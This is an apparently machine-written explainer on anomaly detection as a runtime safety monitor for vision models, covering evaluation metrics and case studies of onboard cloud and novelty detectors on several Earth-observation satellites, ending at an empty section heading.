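# Anomaly detection as a monitor of learned vision model outputs

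## What a monitor checks and how it is judged

Anomaly detection is the search for data that differ from a record of what is normal. Engineers use it to safeguard vision models (classifiers, segmenters and object detectors) that learn their task from example images. While the system runs, a separate program called the monitor measures how unusual each image is and rejects the output of the vision model, called the downstream model, when the image is too unusual. This method relies on the assumption that the downstream model is wrong on unusual images, which is true only some of the time.

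When cloud covers the left third of a satellite picture of hills after a wildfire, a segmentation model that labels each pixel burned or not burned still labels the cloudy pixels, so its map has no gap. Phillips, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *HLS Burn Scar Scenes*, published 804 scenes of the United States for training such models. They filtered the pictures by hand to keep cloud out, and their masks allow only burned, not burned and missing data. A model trained on these scenes has therefore had little cloud to learn from and has no label for it. Burned land shows up in the short-wave and near-infrared bands. According to *TS-SatFire* (2024), a wildfire dataset, cloud and smoke interfere with those bands more than with the mid-infrared used to find active fires.

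The obvious remedy is to read the model's own confidence. Most classifiers turn raw scores $z_k$, one per class, into confidences with the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to one, but they depend only on the gaps between raw scores. Scores of 4 and 0 give the leading class 98%, and so do scores of −20 and −24. Burned and not burned must share the whole 100% whatever the pixel shows, and training on clear pictures doesn't determine the gap that a cloudy pixel will produce. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* against using output scores as they stand, since a model can be wrong with high confidence. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) point out in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that the problem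 is worst on unfamiliar data. Outdoor robots often encounter such data. Ferreira and colleagues still find that monitors based on confidence show promise at spotting strange inputs, though they seem to perform worse at spotting actual errors.

### From image to fallback

For each image, the monitor computes an anomaly score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to accept or reject the downstream model's output. If the monitor rejects the output, the system switches to a fallback. Each of these steps can fail even when the others work.

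A faulty sensor can add noise to an image or shift its pixels, and a monitor that uses the same image as the downstream model has no independent evidence of what the scene contains. Some designs cross-check against a second camera or a laser scanner. This works for tasks that involve geometry, such as finding the edge of a road, but much less well for identifying what is in an image.

An anomaly score can measure the wrong kind of anomaly. Ferreira and colleagues judge that simple pixel statistics are good at catching sensor defects and bad light but poor at catching unfamiliar objects. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, has a better chance of catching unfamiliar content, with its reconstruction error used as the score. But the autoencoder is a second learned model with its own weaknesses, and it may rebuild an image badly even when the downstream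 model handles that image well.

Someone must also choose the threshold at which the monitor rejects an output. A low threshold produces false alarms (rejections of correct outputs), while a high one produces missed failures (acceptances of wrong outputs). In one test in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) chose a cautious threshold, at which the monitor discarded 30% of the training images. Accepting or rejecting a whole output can also be too coarse. If a third of a satellite picture is cloudy, rejecting the picture discards the good map of the other two thirds, and accepting it lets the cloudy third through.

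The fallback, the last step in monitoring, gets the least attention. Rahman and colleagues list the usual fallbacks as a less capable but safe system, a human operator or a fail-safe mode. Handing control to a driver is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway. Guerin and colleagues describe a drone that must make an emergency landing in a city. Its monitor re-examines each candidate landing zone at full resolution and rejects any that seems to contain a road or building. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a good zone can therefore make the drone less safe than it would be without a monitor.

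### Kinds of anomaly

The cloud over the hills is a local anomaly because only part of the image is unusual. Fog, blur and sensor noise are global anomalies because they change the whole image. Averaging the anomaly score over all pixels makes global changes easy to detect but can dilute local ones. For example, if a small cloud covers 2% of a picture and its pixels score ten times the normal value, the average rises by only 18%.

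Shifts also differ in what changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the relation between an input and its correct label, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime pictures and deployed at night. Semantic shift is a change in the content of the scene. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category new classes of object and familiar classes that have new attributes or appear in odd arrangements, such as an overturned truck. Usage varies, and Ferreira and colleagues reserve the word "novelty" for objects that belong to none of the model's classes, such as a dog on the road when the model has no class for dogs.

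How to classify a cloud over burned ground depends on what the user is interested in. It is covariate shift if they are interested in the ground, because the land is still burned and only the image has got worse, but it is a new kind of object if they are interested in the pixels.

### Stated conditions, familiar data and correct answers

People often run together three questions about an image, and most of the confusion in this field seems to come from that.

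A monitor can check whether the system is within its stated conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). The European aviation regulator, EASA, includes limits of environment, geography and time of day among these conditions. An ODD check may not need the image. In the runway-detection experiment of Dario and colleagues, the check uses the aircraft's position and attitude.

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training data, regardless of how well any particular model performs on it.

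Is the model wrong on this image? Write $f(x)$ for the downstream model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ for the correct one. The model scope is the set of images on which the two agree:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An image outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS). The scope is specific to one model, so retraining the network can change it even if the ODD and the training data stay the same.

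Hodge and colleagues distinguish three cases using the example of a traffic-sign detector for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD), while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail on a sign just because of how its developers tuned the training.

For a map, "wrong" needs a definition too, because nearly every map has some wrong pixels. *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025), a study of monitors for Earth-observation models, counts a burn-scar or flood map as a failure when its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the map's pixels, falls below 0.6. For landslides, where the models generally do worse, it lowers the threshold to 0.5. The model scope therefore depends partly on how much error the user will accept.

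### Why unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error

Much of the research on monitors tests them as out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. Researchers mix ordinary images with unfamiliar ones and count how many of the unfamiliar ones the monitor rejects. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this tests the wrong thing, because a monitor is meant to stop errors and unfamiliarity is a rough proxy for error.

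They argue that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. They tested a common type of classifier on brightened test pictures from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. At factor 2 the pictures are clearly altered but the model still classifies about four in five correctly, so whoever builds the benchmark has to decide whether they count as OOD.

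Even an agreed boundary would not match the model scope. In one example, the classifier correctly labels a picture of a cat at the highest brightness setting. The picture is a harmless anomaly, so a monitor that rejects it raises a false alarm. In another example, the classifier mislabels an unaltered test picture of a frog. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images will accept this picture, and the error will go undetected.

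Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using labels that identified the strange images. They tested it on 27 benchmark datasets, with two network designs for each. When the strange images showed objects of unknown classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most tests. It did worse when the strange images were blurred, brightened, pixelated, or adversarially changed, meaning slightly altered to fool the network.

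The size of that gap depends on the mix of images, and the benchmark mix may well make the detector look too good. If the classifier with 93.7% accuracy is given 10,000 ordinary pictures and 10,000 of things outside its ten classes, it gets 630 of the ordinary ones wrong and, necessarily, all of the others. A perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of those 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only 100 pictures are from outside the ten classes, as might happen in a deployment where anomalies are rare, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

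Anomaly scores can still be useful. In the brightness test, the error rate rose from 6.3% to 62.1%, so a picture at the highest setting was about ten times as likely to get a wrong label as an original. OMS is a standard for judging a monitor, whatever signal it uses, and not a recipe for building one. On a two-class task such as burned or not burned, a monitor that caught every error and raised no false alarms would itself be a perfect classifier, because flipping each rejected answer would correct it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, uses the same standard, under which a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, in or out of distribution.

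The choice of standard also changes which monitor looks best. One method in the comparison by Guérin and colleagues, Outside-the-Box, rejects an image when the network's internal features fall outside the range recorded in training. It clearly caught the largest share of actual errors, but ranking the monitors by OOD detection did not show this. They also found a small improvement that makes sense only under OMS. The classifier was wrong on 127 of its 50,000 training images, and treating such images as "normal" widens the range that the monitor accepts. Leaving them out takes almost no work, and it raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% on average across the tests.

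### The metrics

A monitor's decision can turn out in four ways.

| | Output wrong | Output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor rejects | true positive (TP) | false alarm (FP) |
| Monitor accepts | missed failure (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Precision is the share of rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor caught:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

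An OOD evaluation uses the same formulas with "image anomalous" in place of "output wrong". A reported recall of 95% can therefore mean that the monitor flagged 95% of the wrong outputs or 95% of the anomalous images, depending on which evaluation the paper used.

Both numbers depend on the threshold. The AUC does not. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate, $FP/(FP+TN)$, as the threshold slides from one end to the other. With $s$ for the anomaly score, and ignoring ties, it equals a probability:

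$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{anomalous}}) > s(x_{\text{normal}})\big)$$

An uninformative anomaly score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC is the same whether anomalies make up half of the images or one in a thousand, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but unhelpful for estimating how many alarms an operator will face.

Three further metrics count outcomes over all $n$ images. Guerin and colleagues introduced them, and Dario and colleagues reduced them to a simple form for images judged one at a time:

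$$\text{SG} = \frac{TP}{n}, \qquad \text{RH} = \frac{FN}{n}, \qquad \text{AC} = \frac{FP}{n}$$

Safety gain (SG) is the fraction of images on which the monitor rejected a wrong output. Residual hazard (RH) is the fraction on which it accepted a wrong output. Availability cost (AC) is the fraction on which it rejected a correct output. SG and RH add up to the downstream model's error rate without a monitor, and SG divided by that error rate is the monitor's recall.

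The original definitions are more general. They use a safety return $R^S$ and a mission return $R^M$, which add up how safe the system is and how much of its job it gets done in the time after a prediction. With $m$ for the monitor and $f^*$ for a model that is always right, the metrics are averages over the conditions of use:

$$\text{SG} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\big], \quad \text{RH} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\big], \quad \text{AC} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\big]$$

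The general form of the metrics includes the effect of the fallback, which can change how a monitor is judged. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames, with smoke, sun flare, noise and other faults added to the images. The monitor looked for low contrast and for detections that appeared implausibly from one frame to the next, and any alarm stopped the car. It did well when scored frame by frame (SG 0.187, RH 0.060, AC 0.065). They then scored it by accidents and by how long the car kept moving. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in 15% of the runs. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but reduced availability by 80%, because it raised a false alarm in about one frame out of fifteen and a single alarm ended the trip.

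The simple form also treats all errors as equally bad. Reading a 30 km/h sign as 20 causes a short delay, while reading a stop sign as a 30 km/h sign can kill someone. Even so, other papers, such as *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), have adopted the three metrics because these metrics put a monitor's benefits and drawbacks on the same scale.

### A worked example with rare errors

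In an illustrative example, a downstream model processes 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. Its monitor catches 45 of the 50 errors (90%) and rejects 95 of the 950 correct outputs (10%). Only 45 of its 140 alarms are therefore real errors, a precision of 32%. The safety gain is 0.045, the residual hazard is 0.005 and the availability cost is 0.095.

The cause is the base rate, the fraction $\pi$ of outputs that are wrong to begin with. For recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $a$,

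$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)}$$

The share of alarms that are real falls as the downstream model improves. If 50 outputs in 10,000 are wrong, the same monitor raises 1,040 alarms, of which 45 (about 4%) are real. To make half of the alarms real in the original example, the monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to below 5% with the same recall.

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. In the original example it accepts 860 outputs, of which 5 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted outputs falls from 5% to 0.6%. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues report results this way, calling the fraction of outputs accepted "coverage" (86% in the example) and the failure rate among them "risk". Whether 95 needless rejections are acceptable depends on the fallback. In their design, rejected maps would go to a human analyst, who loses some time on each. An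 aircraft that breaks off a landing because of a false alarm has to fly the approach again.

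## Cloud filtering and local novelty detection on the EO-1 satellite

NASA's Earth Observing 1 (EO-1) satellite, in operation from 2000, could record more data than it could send to the ground. Between November 2016 and March 2017, a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested three onboard programs that could help decide what to send first. Two were designed to detect clouds, and the third gave a high score to anything that stood out from its surroundings. *Cloud Filtering and Novelty Detection using Onboard Machine Learning* (Wagstaff, Altinok and colleagues, 2017) describes the test.

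The satellite's main instrument, Hyperion, records 220 wavelength bands, but each program could use only three of them, over a strip 256 pixels wide. The processor ran at 12 MHz and had to emulate all floating-point arithmetic in software, which is slow.

### Two detectors trained on cloud

The first cloud detector was a random decision forest. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a pixel and its neighbours, each result determining the next test, until it reaches a label. A forest combines several trees, each trained on a slightly different part of the data. The best forest that fitted in EO-1's memory had two trees of nine nodes each. To label a pixel, it used the 5 by 5 block of pixels around it, in blue, green and red light. The team trained it on four images in which people had marked pixels as clear or cloudy.

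The second detector, Bayesian thresholding, uses the fact that clouds are bright at some wavelengths where most ground is dark. Training finds the brightness in each band that best separates cloudy pixels from clear ones. The detector then classifies each pixel without regard to its neighbours. It used one blue band and two short-wave infrared bands, and the team trained it on 11 labelled images.

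On labelled images kept out of training, the forest detected cloudy pixels with a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 77.2%, compared with 90.6% and 65.8% for the thresholds. These figures measure the detection of clouds, not of a model's errors. At these rates, for every 1,000 cloudy pixels, the forest finds 772 and wrongly marks about 41 clear ones, while the thresholds find 658 and wrongly mark about 68.

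The team accepted missing a quarter or a third of the cloud in exchange for higher precision, because a false detection could lead the satellite to delay or delete a good picture of the ground, while a missed cloud wastes some of the downlink. For the flight, they raised the brightness thresholds slightly, giving up some recall for fewer false detections.

The forest ran 22 times in orbit, and data gaps or corruption spoiled three of the results. Eight of the remaining 19 scenes were cloudy, and the forest found cloud in six of them. The two it missed had very thin cloud or low light. In two other scenes it reported cloud where there was only snow or a bright surface deposit. The thresholds came later and ran only seven times. They found cloud in two of three cloudy scenes, missed one with thin cloud, and made no false detections.

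Wagstaff and colleagues judge that the detectors did at least as well in orbit as in ground tests, but this is hard to check because the ground tests counted pixels and the flight results count scenes. Six of the eight scenes that the random forest flagged as cloudy did contain cloud. The thresholds made no false detections, perhaps partly because snow is much darker than cloud in the short-wave infrared, but four cloud-free scenes are too few to tell. Bright ground has remained a problem for later instruments. Thompson (2022) listed arid land among the challenges for onboard cloud screening on EMIT, a NASA spectrometer on the International Space Station.

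The thresholds took 18 minutes to process an image of 256 by 1,024 pixels. The forest averaged 52 minutes, and its time varied because different pixels take different paths through the trees. The novelty program averaged 160 minutes, or about 27 pixels a second. The team recommended running it on one band in future, which would cut the time to about 53 minutes. Using one band had made no significant difference to the results.

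### A score for anything unusual nearby

A cloud detector needs labelled examples of cloud, and it is of no use for a smoke plume or a faulty sensor unless these happen to look like cloud. The novelty program needed no labels. It gave each pixel an anomaly score called salience, which measures how far the pixel's brightness is from that of the pixels around it:

$$S(p, w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i |p - i|\,P_w(i)$$

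Here $p$ is the intensity of the pixel being scored, $w$ is the square window around it, and $i$ runs over the possible intensities. $P_w(i)$ is the window's histogram, taken here as the fraction of its pixels that have intensity $i$. $M$ is a normalising factor, the largest salience possible for a window of that size and histogram. Without $M$, the score is the average difference in intensity between the pixel and those in its window. On EO-1 the window was 31 by 31 pixels. The program scored each of its three bands separately and kept the highest score.

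Suppose that a cloud of intensity 200 lies over ground of intensity 50, a difference of 150. If the cloud fills 61 pixels of the window, a cloud pixel differs by 150 from the other 900 and by nothing from its fellow cloud pixels. Leaving out $M$, it scores

$$150 \times \frac{900}{961} \approx 140$$

As the cloud fills more of the window, the score of a cloud pixel falls and that of a ground pixel rises.

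| Cloud in the window | Score of a cloud pixel | Score of a ground pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 61 pixels | 140 | 10 |
| About half | 75 | 75 |
| 900 pixels | 10 | 140 |
| All 961 pixels | 0 | (none left) |

A pixel on the straight edge of a large cloud has cloud in about half of its window, so it scores about 75. Fifteen pixels further in, the window contains only cloud, and the score would be zero if the cloud were uniformly bright. Real clouds vary in brightness, so a map of the scores would show a large cloud as a bright outline with a nearly empty middle. This fits the program's 19 results from orbit, in which the high-scoring regions included mountains, channels, streambeds, buildings and the edges of clouds.

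The third row of the table is more awkward because salience measures rarity within 31 pixels, and either cloud or ground can be rare. When cloud covers most of the window, a small gap in it scores as high as a small cloud over clear land.

Widening the comparison to the whole scene moves the problem without removing it. A common score of that kind is the Reed-Xiaoli detector, or RX. Zilberstein, Candela and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Onboard Inference for Earth Science Applications*, prepared a version for a newer satellite. With $x$ for a pixel's values across the bands, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the scene, it is

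$$\text{RX}(x) = (x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

In a single band, a pixel's novelty score is its squared distance from the scene's mean divided by the scene's variance. If a uniform cloud fills a fraction $c$ of a scene with uniform ground, each cloud pixel scores $(1-c)/c$, however bright the cloud is. The score is 99 for a cloud over 1% of the scene, 1 for a cloud over half of it and 0.11 for a cloud over 90%. Recognising an overcast scene as abnormal therefore requires comparing it with something outside the scene, such as a record of earlier images. The scores then depend on how well that record matches the images the satellite takes.

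### From a download queue to a trust check

The three programs were meant for setting priorities, and none of them could reject another model's output. Using them as a monitor would change which mistakes matter. If the burn-scar model from the previous section labeled an image that was one-third cloud, the random forest, with its recall of 77.2%, would miss about 23% of the cloudy pixels. Nearly 8% of the finished map would then be labels for cloudy pixels that the monitor had accepted. In a download queue, the same misses would only waste some bandwidth. A monitor would therefore need a lower threshold for marking pixels as cloudy, which would cause more false alarms over snow and bright soil.

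The novelty score would also be used differently. On EO-1, a high score was a reason to send a region to the ground sooner, since it might contain a discovery, but in a monitor it would be a reason to distrust the downstream model's output for that region. Yet one of the regions that scored high in orbit was a group of buildings in Thailand, which a model trained to map buildings might well label correctly.

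A queue also needs only a ranking, so the most unusual region goes first even if nothing in the scene is very unusual. A monitor has to compare the score with a threshold that works in every scene. For a monitor, the empty middle of a large cloud is a serious fault, because the monitor would accept whatever the downstream model reported there.

The test would also have to compare the detectors' output with a downstream model's errors. Wagstaff and colleagues compared it with the clouds in the scenes, which suited their purpose. A thin cloud that the forest misses is harmless if the downstream model still gives the right output, and their results don't show how often that would happen.

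### Onboard cloud screening in 2025 and 2026

Both cloud detectors in the EO-1 test examined pictures that the satellite had already taken. JPL's new method, Dynamic Targeting, looks for clouds before the satellite takes the main picture. Clouds can block an optical satellite's view as much as two-thirds of the time, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). Dynamic Targeting was first tested in flight in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized commercial satellite.

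In *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025), the satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground about 500 km ahead. A neural network marks the clouds in this picture, and the program averages the marks along the direction of flight to measure how cloudy each strip is. It then picks the clearest window and looks up the roll angle needed to see it. Meanwhile, the satellite tilts back, and it takes the main picture 60 to 90 seconds after the first. It can also cancel the main picture if the view ahead is cloudy. The faster of the two detectors in the EO-1 test would still have been running 16 minutes later.

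Looking 50 degrees ahead misaligned the colour bands, which disrupted the first cloud classifiers because they compared several bands. The change in viewing angle was enough to make images from the same camera unfamiliar. The team switched to a classifier that uses a single panchromatic (black-and-white) band.

Chien and colleagues call the flights of July to September 2025 a successful demonstration, but they don't report how many cloud detections were right or wrong. The closest published figure is from ground tests by Zilberstein and colleagues, who measured 97.5% accuracy for a cloud network built for the same satellite. The network takes about half a second per input on the satellite's type of AI chip. They trained and tested it mostly on images from other satellites. They warn that, without longer wavelengths, snow, shorelines and other bright objects cause more errors, as they did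 for the forest.

The European Space Agency (ESA) has come closer to a trust check with Φsat-2, a small satellite launched in August 2024 to test AI programs in orbit. One program detects cloud, and the satellite can discard pictures in which cloud hides the ground. ESA's *AI for cloud detection* explains that other programs can call the cloud detector, and its output then becomes the next program's input. Users can have its thresholds changed. The developer, KP Labs, suggests in *Boosting In-Orbit Cloud Detection with AI* (2024) that figures such as the percentage of cloudy pixels could help the other programs avoid misclassifications.

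The cloud detector on Φsat-2 helps decide whether an image is reliable enough for another model to use. None of the three programs in the EO-1 test did this, although an older cloud filter on EO-1 had screened images for programs that classified floods, snow and ice. It is not yet known whether the Φsat-2 service prevents errors. *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026) describes the service and a measure of how scattered the clouds are, but reports neither the detector's accuracy nor its effect on the other programs.

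### What a new sensor does to a detector

Developers have to train most of these detectors before their satellite has sent back any pictures, so they use pictures from older satellites. Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025), in *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, measured how much this can reduce accuracy. They trained a cloud classifier on images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 to 20 metres across, and tested it on images from the Australian satellite Kanyini, with pixels 75 metres across. Its accuracy was 39.8%, worse than a coin toss, with false positives at 47.4%. After they retrained the last part of the network on labelled Kanyini images, accuracy rose to 97.2% and false positives fell to 0.8%. A payload fault prevented a test on Kanyini itself, so they ran the model on a ground copy of its hardware. They also ran it on the International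 Space Station, where the camera had failed too, using scenes they had uploaded.

In the same study, a flood-mapping model built on the same network did slightly better on Kanyini's images than on images like those it was trained on, even before retraining. Kanyini's images were unfamiliar to both models, but only the unadapted cloud classifier failed on them. If that classifier had monitored the flood model, it would probably have rejected many good flood maps.

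The damage is not always so large. OroraTech, a German company that watches for wildfires, has only thermal images from its FOREST-2 satellites, and clouds in these images are hard to tell from other cold surfaces. *Transfer Learning for Onboard Cloud Segmentation in Thermal Earth Observation* (Wölki, Liesenhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained on images from the older American satellite Landsat 7 labelled 83.0% of FOREST-2 pixels correctly. Adding about 500 labelled crops from FOREST-2 to the training data raised this to 91.0%. About two-thirds of the pixels are clear, so a program that labelled every pixel clear would be correct on about 67% of them. The network processes a full image in under five seconds on a computer like the one on board.

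General novelty scores have the same difficulty, which also arose in orbit with a second program on Φsat-2. The program looks for oil, algae and sediment at sea by comparing each patch of water with a learned record of normal sea. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small network condenses each patch of 32 by 32 pixels into 16 numbers. A statistical model of normal patches then scores how far these numbers are from its training data. Because the record doesn't come from the scene being scored, a large anomaly isn't necessarily missed, as it is with salience.

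The team built that record from simulated images because the satellite had not yet flown. The program ran correctly on board, and its scores on a real image almost exactly matched those from a reference run on the ground. But on two real images, it marked large areas of ordinary sea as anomalous. The real images used a different brightness scale from the simulated ones, and the team's simple correction was not enough. The simulation also started from Sentinel-2 images, which are much less detailed. A learned cloud detector on another satellite, SpIRIT, likewise failed after launch.

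The team retrained the program on 16 real images and tested it on eight others. The novelty score reached 100% precision and 89.2% recall, compared with 66.5% and 55.1% for sediment in the simulated tests. The team notes that part of the gain may come from easier scoring, because the new test leaves out pixels where the experts could not tell sea from sediment or algae. They also dropped oil, which the program had almost never found in simulation. As of October 2026, they had not uploaded the retrained version to the satellite.

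## A cloud detector that failed in orbit on the SpIRIT satellite

SpIRIT, a nanosatellite that the University of Melbourne launched in December 2023, carried a cloud detector trained on another satellite's images. In orbit, the detector could barely distinguish cloudy images from clear ones. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure and the team's attempt to retrain the detector without sending its training images to Earth.

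Unlike the pixel-by-pixel filters on EO-1, the detector labelled each whole image cloudy or clear. It was a compact neural network with about 2.5 million parameters. The team started from weights learned on everyday photographs and trained the network on 76,800 tiles from Sentinel-2. A tile counted as cloudy if cloud covered more than 20% of it, as it did in 58,154 of the tiles (76%). SpIRIT's images were much less detailed, with each pixel spanning about 200 metres of ground and covering at least 100 times the area of a Sentinel-2 pixel. The team also lists light, viewing angle, atmosphere and sensor effects as things that change in orbit, but did not test which of these caused the failure.

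The detector was tested on 128 images from orbit, 95 of them cloudy. Its AUC for telling cloudy images from clear ones was 0.555, barely above chance. It found only 18.5% of the cloudy images, so as a monitor for another model it would have let the other 81.5% through.

The published rates don't quite fit 128 images. Finding 17 of 95 cloudy images would give 17.9%, and finding 18 would give 18.9%. All the rates fit 65 cloudy and 33 clear images exactly, so the evaluation seems to have left out 30 cloudy ones.

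### Why recalibration could not repair it

The team first recalibrated the detector, which changes how its raw score $\ell$ becomes a probability but leaves the network alone. They used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $T$ and $B$, to labelled images:

$$p_{\text{cal}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell-B)/T}}$$

They also raised the threshold for "cloudy" from 0.5 to 0.685, the value that gave the best F1 without too many false detections. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. For comparison, the last row shows a detector that labels every image "cloudy".

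| | Cloudy images found | Clear images called cloudy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 65 | 4 of 33 | 0.296 | 0.555 |
| Recalibrated | 31 of 65 | 8 of 33 | 0.596 | 0.555 |
| Always "cloudy" | 65 of 65 | 33 of 33 | 0.798 | 0.5 |

F1 doubled because the recalibrated detector classified 39 images as cloudy instead of 16, and most of the images were cloudy. The AUC stayed the same because it depends only on the order of the scores, which recalibration with a positive $T$ preserves. Recalibration works well for a detector that ranks images well but has its threshold in the wrong place, as can happen when it moves between regions, but SpIRIT's detector no longer ranked images well.

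The recalibrated probabilities were also nearly all the same. In a later sample of 20 images, 17 had probabilities within 0.02 of the threshold. Calibration should produce this result when the score contains almost no information, because the best estimate for each image is then the overall share of cloudy images, which was 66% in the 98 images and 74% in the full set.

### Retraining without sending the images down

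SpIRIT could send down about 1 MB a day and receive about 100 KB, shared among its instruments. A full image took 6 to 7 MB, about a week's worth of downloads, so the team left the images on board. The satellite sent down the detector's raw scores with the time and place of each image, and the team sent labels back up.

Most of the labels came from weather data, not from the images themselves. For each image, the team looked up cloud cover in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, on a 6 by 6 grid extending one degree of latitude and longitude either side of the image's centre. If the average was above 20%, they labelled the image cloudy. Machine-learning researchers call such labels weak because they take little effort to produce and some will be wrong.

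A regional average is a poor guide to a single image when the weather is patchy, so the team also measured how much the 36 values varied. If their standard deviation was below 20 percentage points, the team kept the label based on the weather data. One such image had average cloud cover of 99.75% and a deviation of 0.76. If the deviation was higher, as for an image with an average of 42.67% and a deviation of 35.39, the satellite sent down a thumbnail of about 500 KB for a person to judge. People labelled 27 of the 128 images, and the other 101 labels came from the weather data.

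The satellite could train on only ten images at a time. To choose them, the team compared the recalibrated probability with the average cloud cover $w$, written as a fraction, and took the ten images with the largest disagreement:

$$\delta = |p_{\text{cal}} - w|$$

All ten selected images were clear. This was almost inevitable because nearly every probability was close to 0.7, which gives a disagreement of 0.7 for an image under a clear sky ($w = 0$) but only 0.3 for one under full cloud ($w = 1$). An image just over the 20% line would have a disagreement of about 0.5, below the lowest value among the selected ten, 0.564. The rule was meant to find the detector's worst mistakes, but it selected the clearest skies and could hardly have selected any of the cloudy images that the original detector had missed.

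The satellite then trained only the network's last layer, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a score. It went through the ten images five times, adjusting the layer after each image.

### The 20-image audit

The team planned to run the retrained detector on the other 118 images but recovered results for only 20. The satellite began to malfunction in early January 2026, according to the University of Melbourne's *A 690-million-kilometre journey through space ends for Australia’s SpIRIT mission*, and the operators could not restore reliable contact. Of the 20 images, 17 were cloudy and three were clear. The labels came from weather data for 16 of the images and from people for the other four.

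| | Cloudy images found (of 17) | Clear images called cloudy (of 3) | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.284 |
| Recalibrated | 7 | 2 | 0.538 | 0.284 |
| Retrained | 17 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.794 |
| Always "cloudy" | 17 | 3 | 0.919 | 0.5 |

The rise in F1 from 0.100 to 0.971 overstates the improvement, because a detector that labels every image cloudy scores 0.919 on the same images. Such a detector would be useless as a monitor, since it would reject everything. The retrained detector scores higher because it correctly labels two images as clear. That is some evidence of skill, because two images picked at random from the 20 would both be clear only 1.6% of the time.

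Joukhadar and colleagues warn that the sample is small and lopsided. To see how much the scores depended on particular images, they resampled the 20 results with replacement 5,000 times, drawing 17 cloudy images and three clear ones each time. The middle 95% of AUC values ran from 0 to 0.765 for the original detector and from 0.412 to 1 for the retrained one, so the ranges overlap widely. The same range for the retrained detector's F1 was 0.919 to 1. The lower end equals the score for calling every image cloudy, because about one redraw in 27 picks the misjudged clear image all three times. The team also found that F1 stayed above 0.90 for thresholds from 0.01 to 0.97, but this is weaker support than it seems because calling every image cloudy would also give an F1 above 0.90.

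The comparison also had an unusually low baseline. The original detector's AUC was 0.284 on these 20 images, well below chance, but 0.555 on the larger set.

After the satellite trained the detector on ten clear images, the detector classified 18 of the 20 images as cloudy, up from three. The probability for one cloudy image rose from 0.456 to 1.000. This shift is the oddest result, because training on clear images should have made the detector more likely to classify images as clear. Joukhadar and colleagues don't explain it.

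The arithmetic of the last layer shows what an explanation would need. Write $f(x)$ for the features of an image $x$. The last layer multiplies them by its weights and adds a constant. In plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, training on a clear image $c$ that the detector gives a cloud probability $p(c)$ changes the raw score of $x$ by

$$\Delta \ell(x) = -\eta\, p(c)\,\big(f(c)\cdot f(x) + 1\big)$$

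The score of $x$ goes up only if $f(c)\cdot f(x)$ is below −1, which means that the features of the two images point in roughly opposite directions. This may be true of clear and cloudy images in this network, but the published results include no feature values. The formula is also only a guide, because the team used an optimiser that rescales each step. The team doesn't report the retrained detector's scores on its ten training images, which would have been a simple check that the training had worked as intended.

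### Watching the size of the answer

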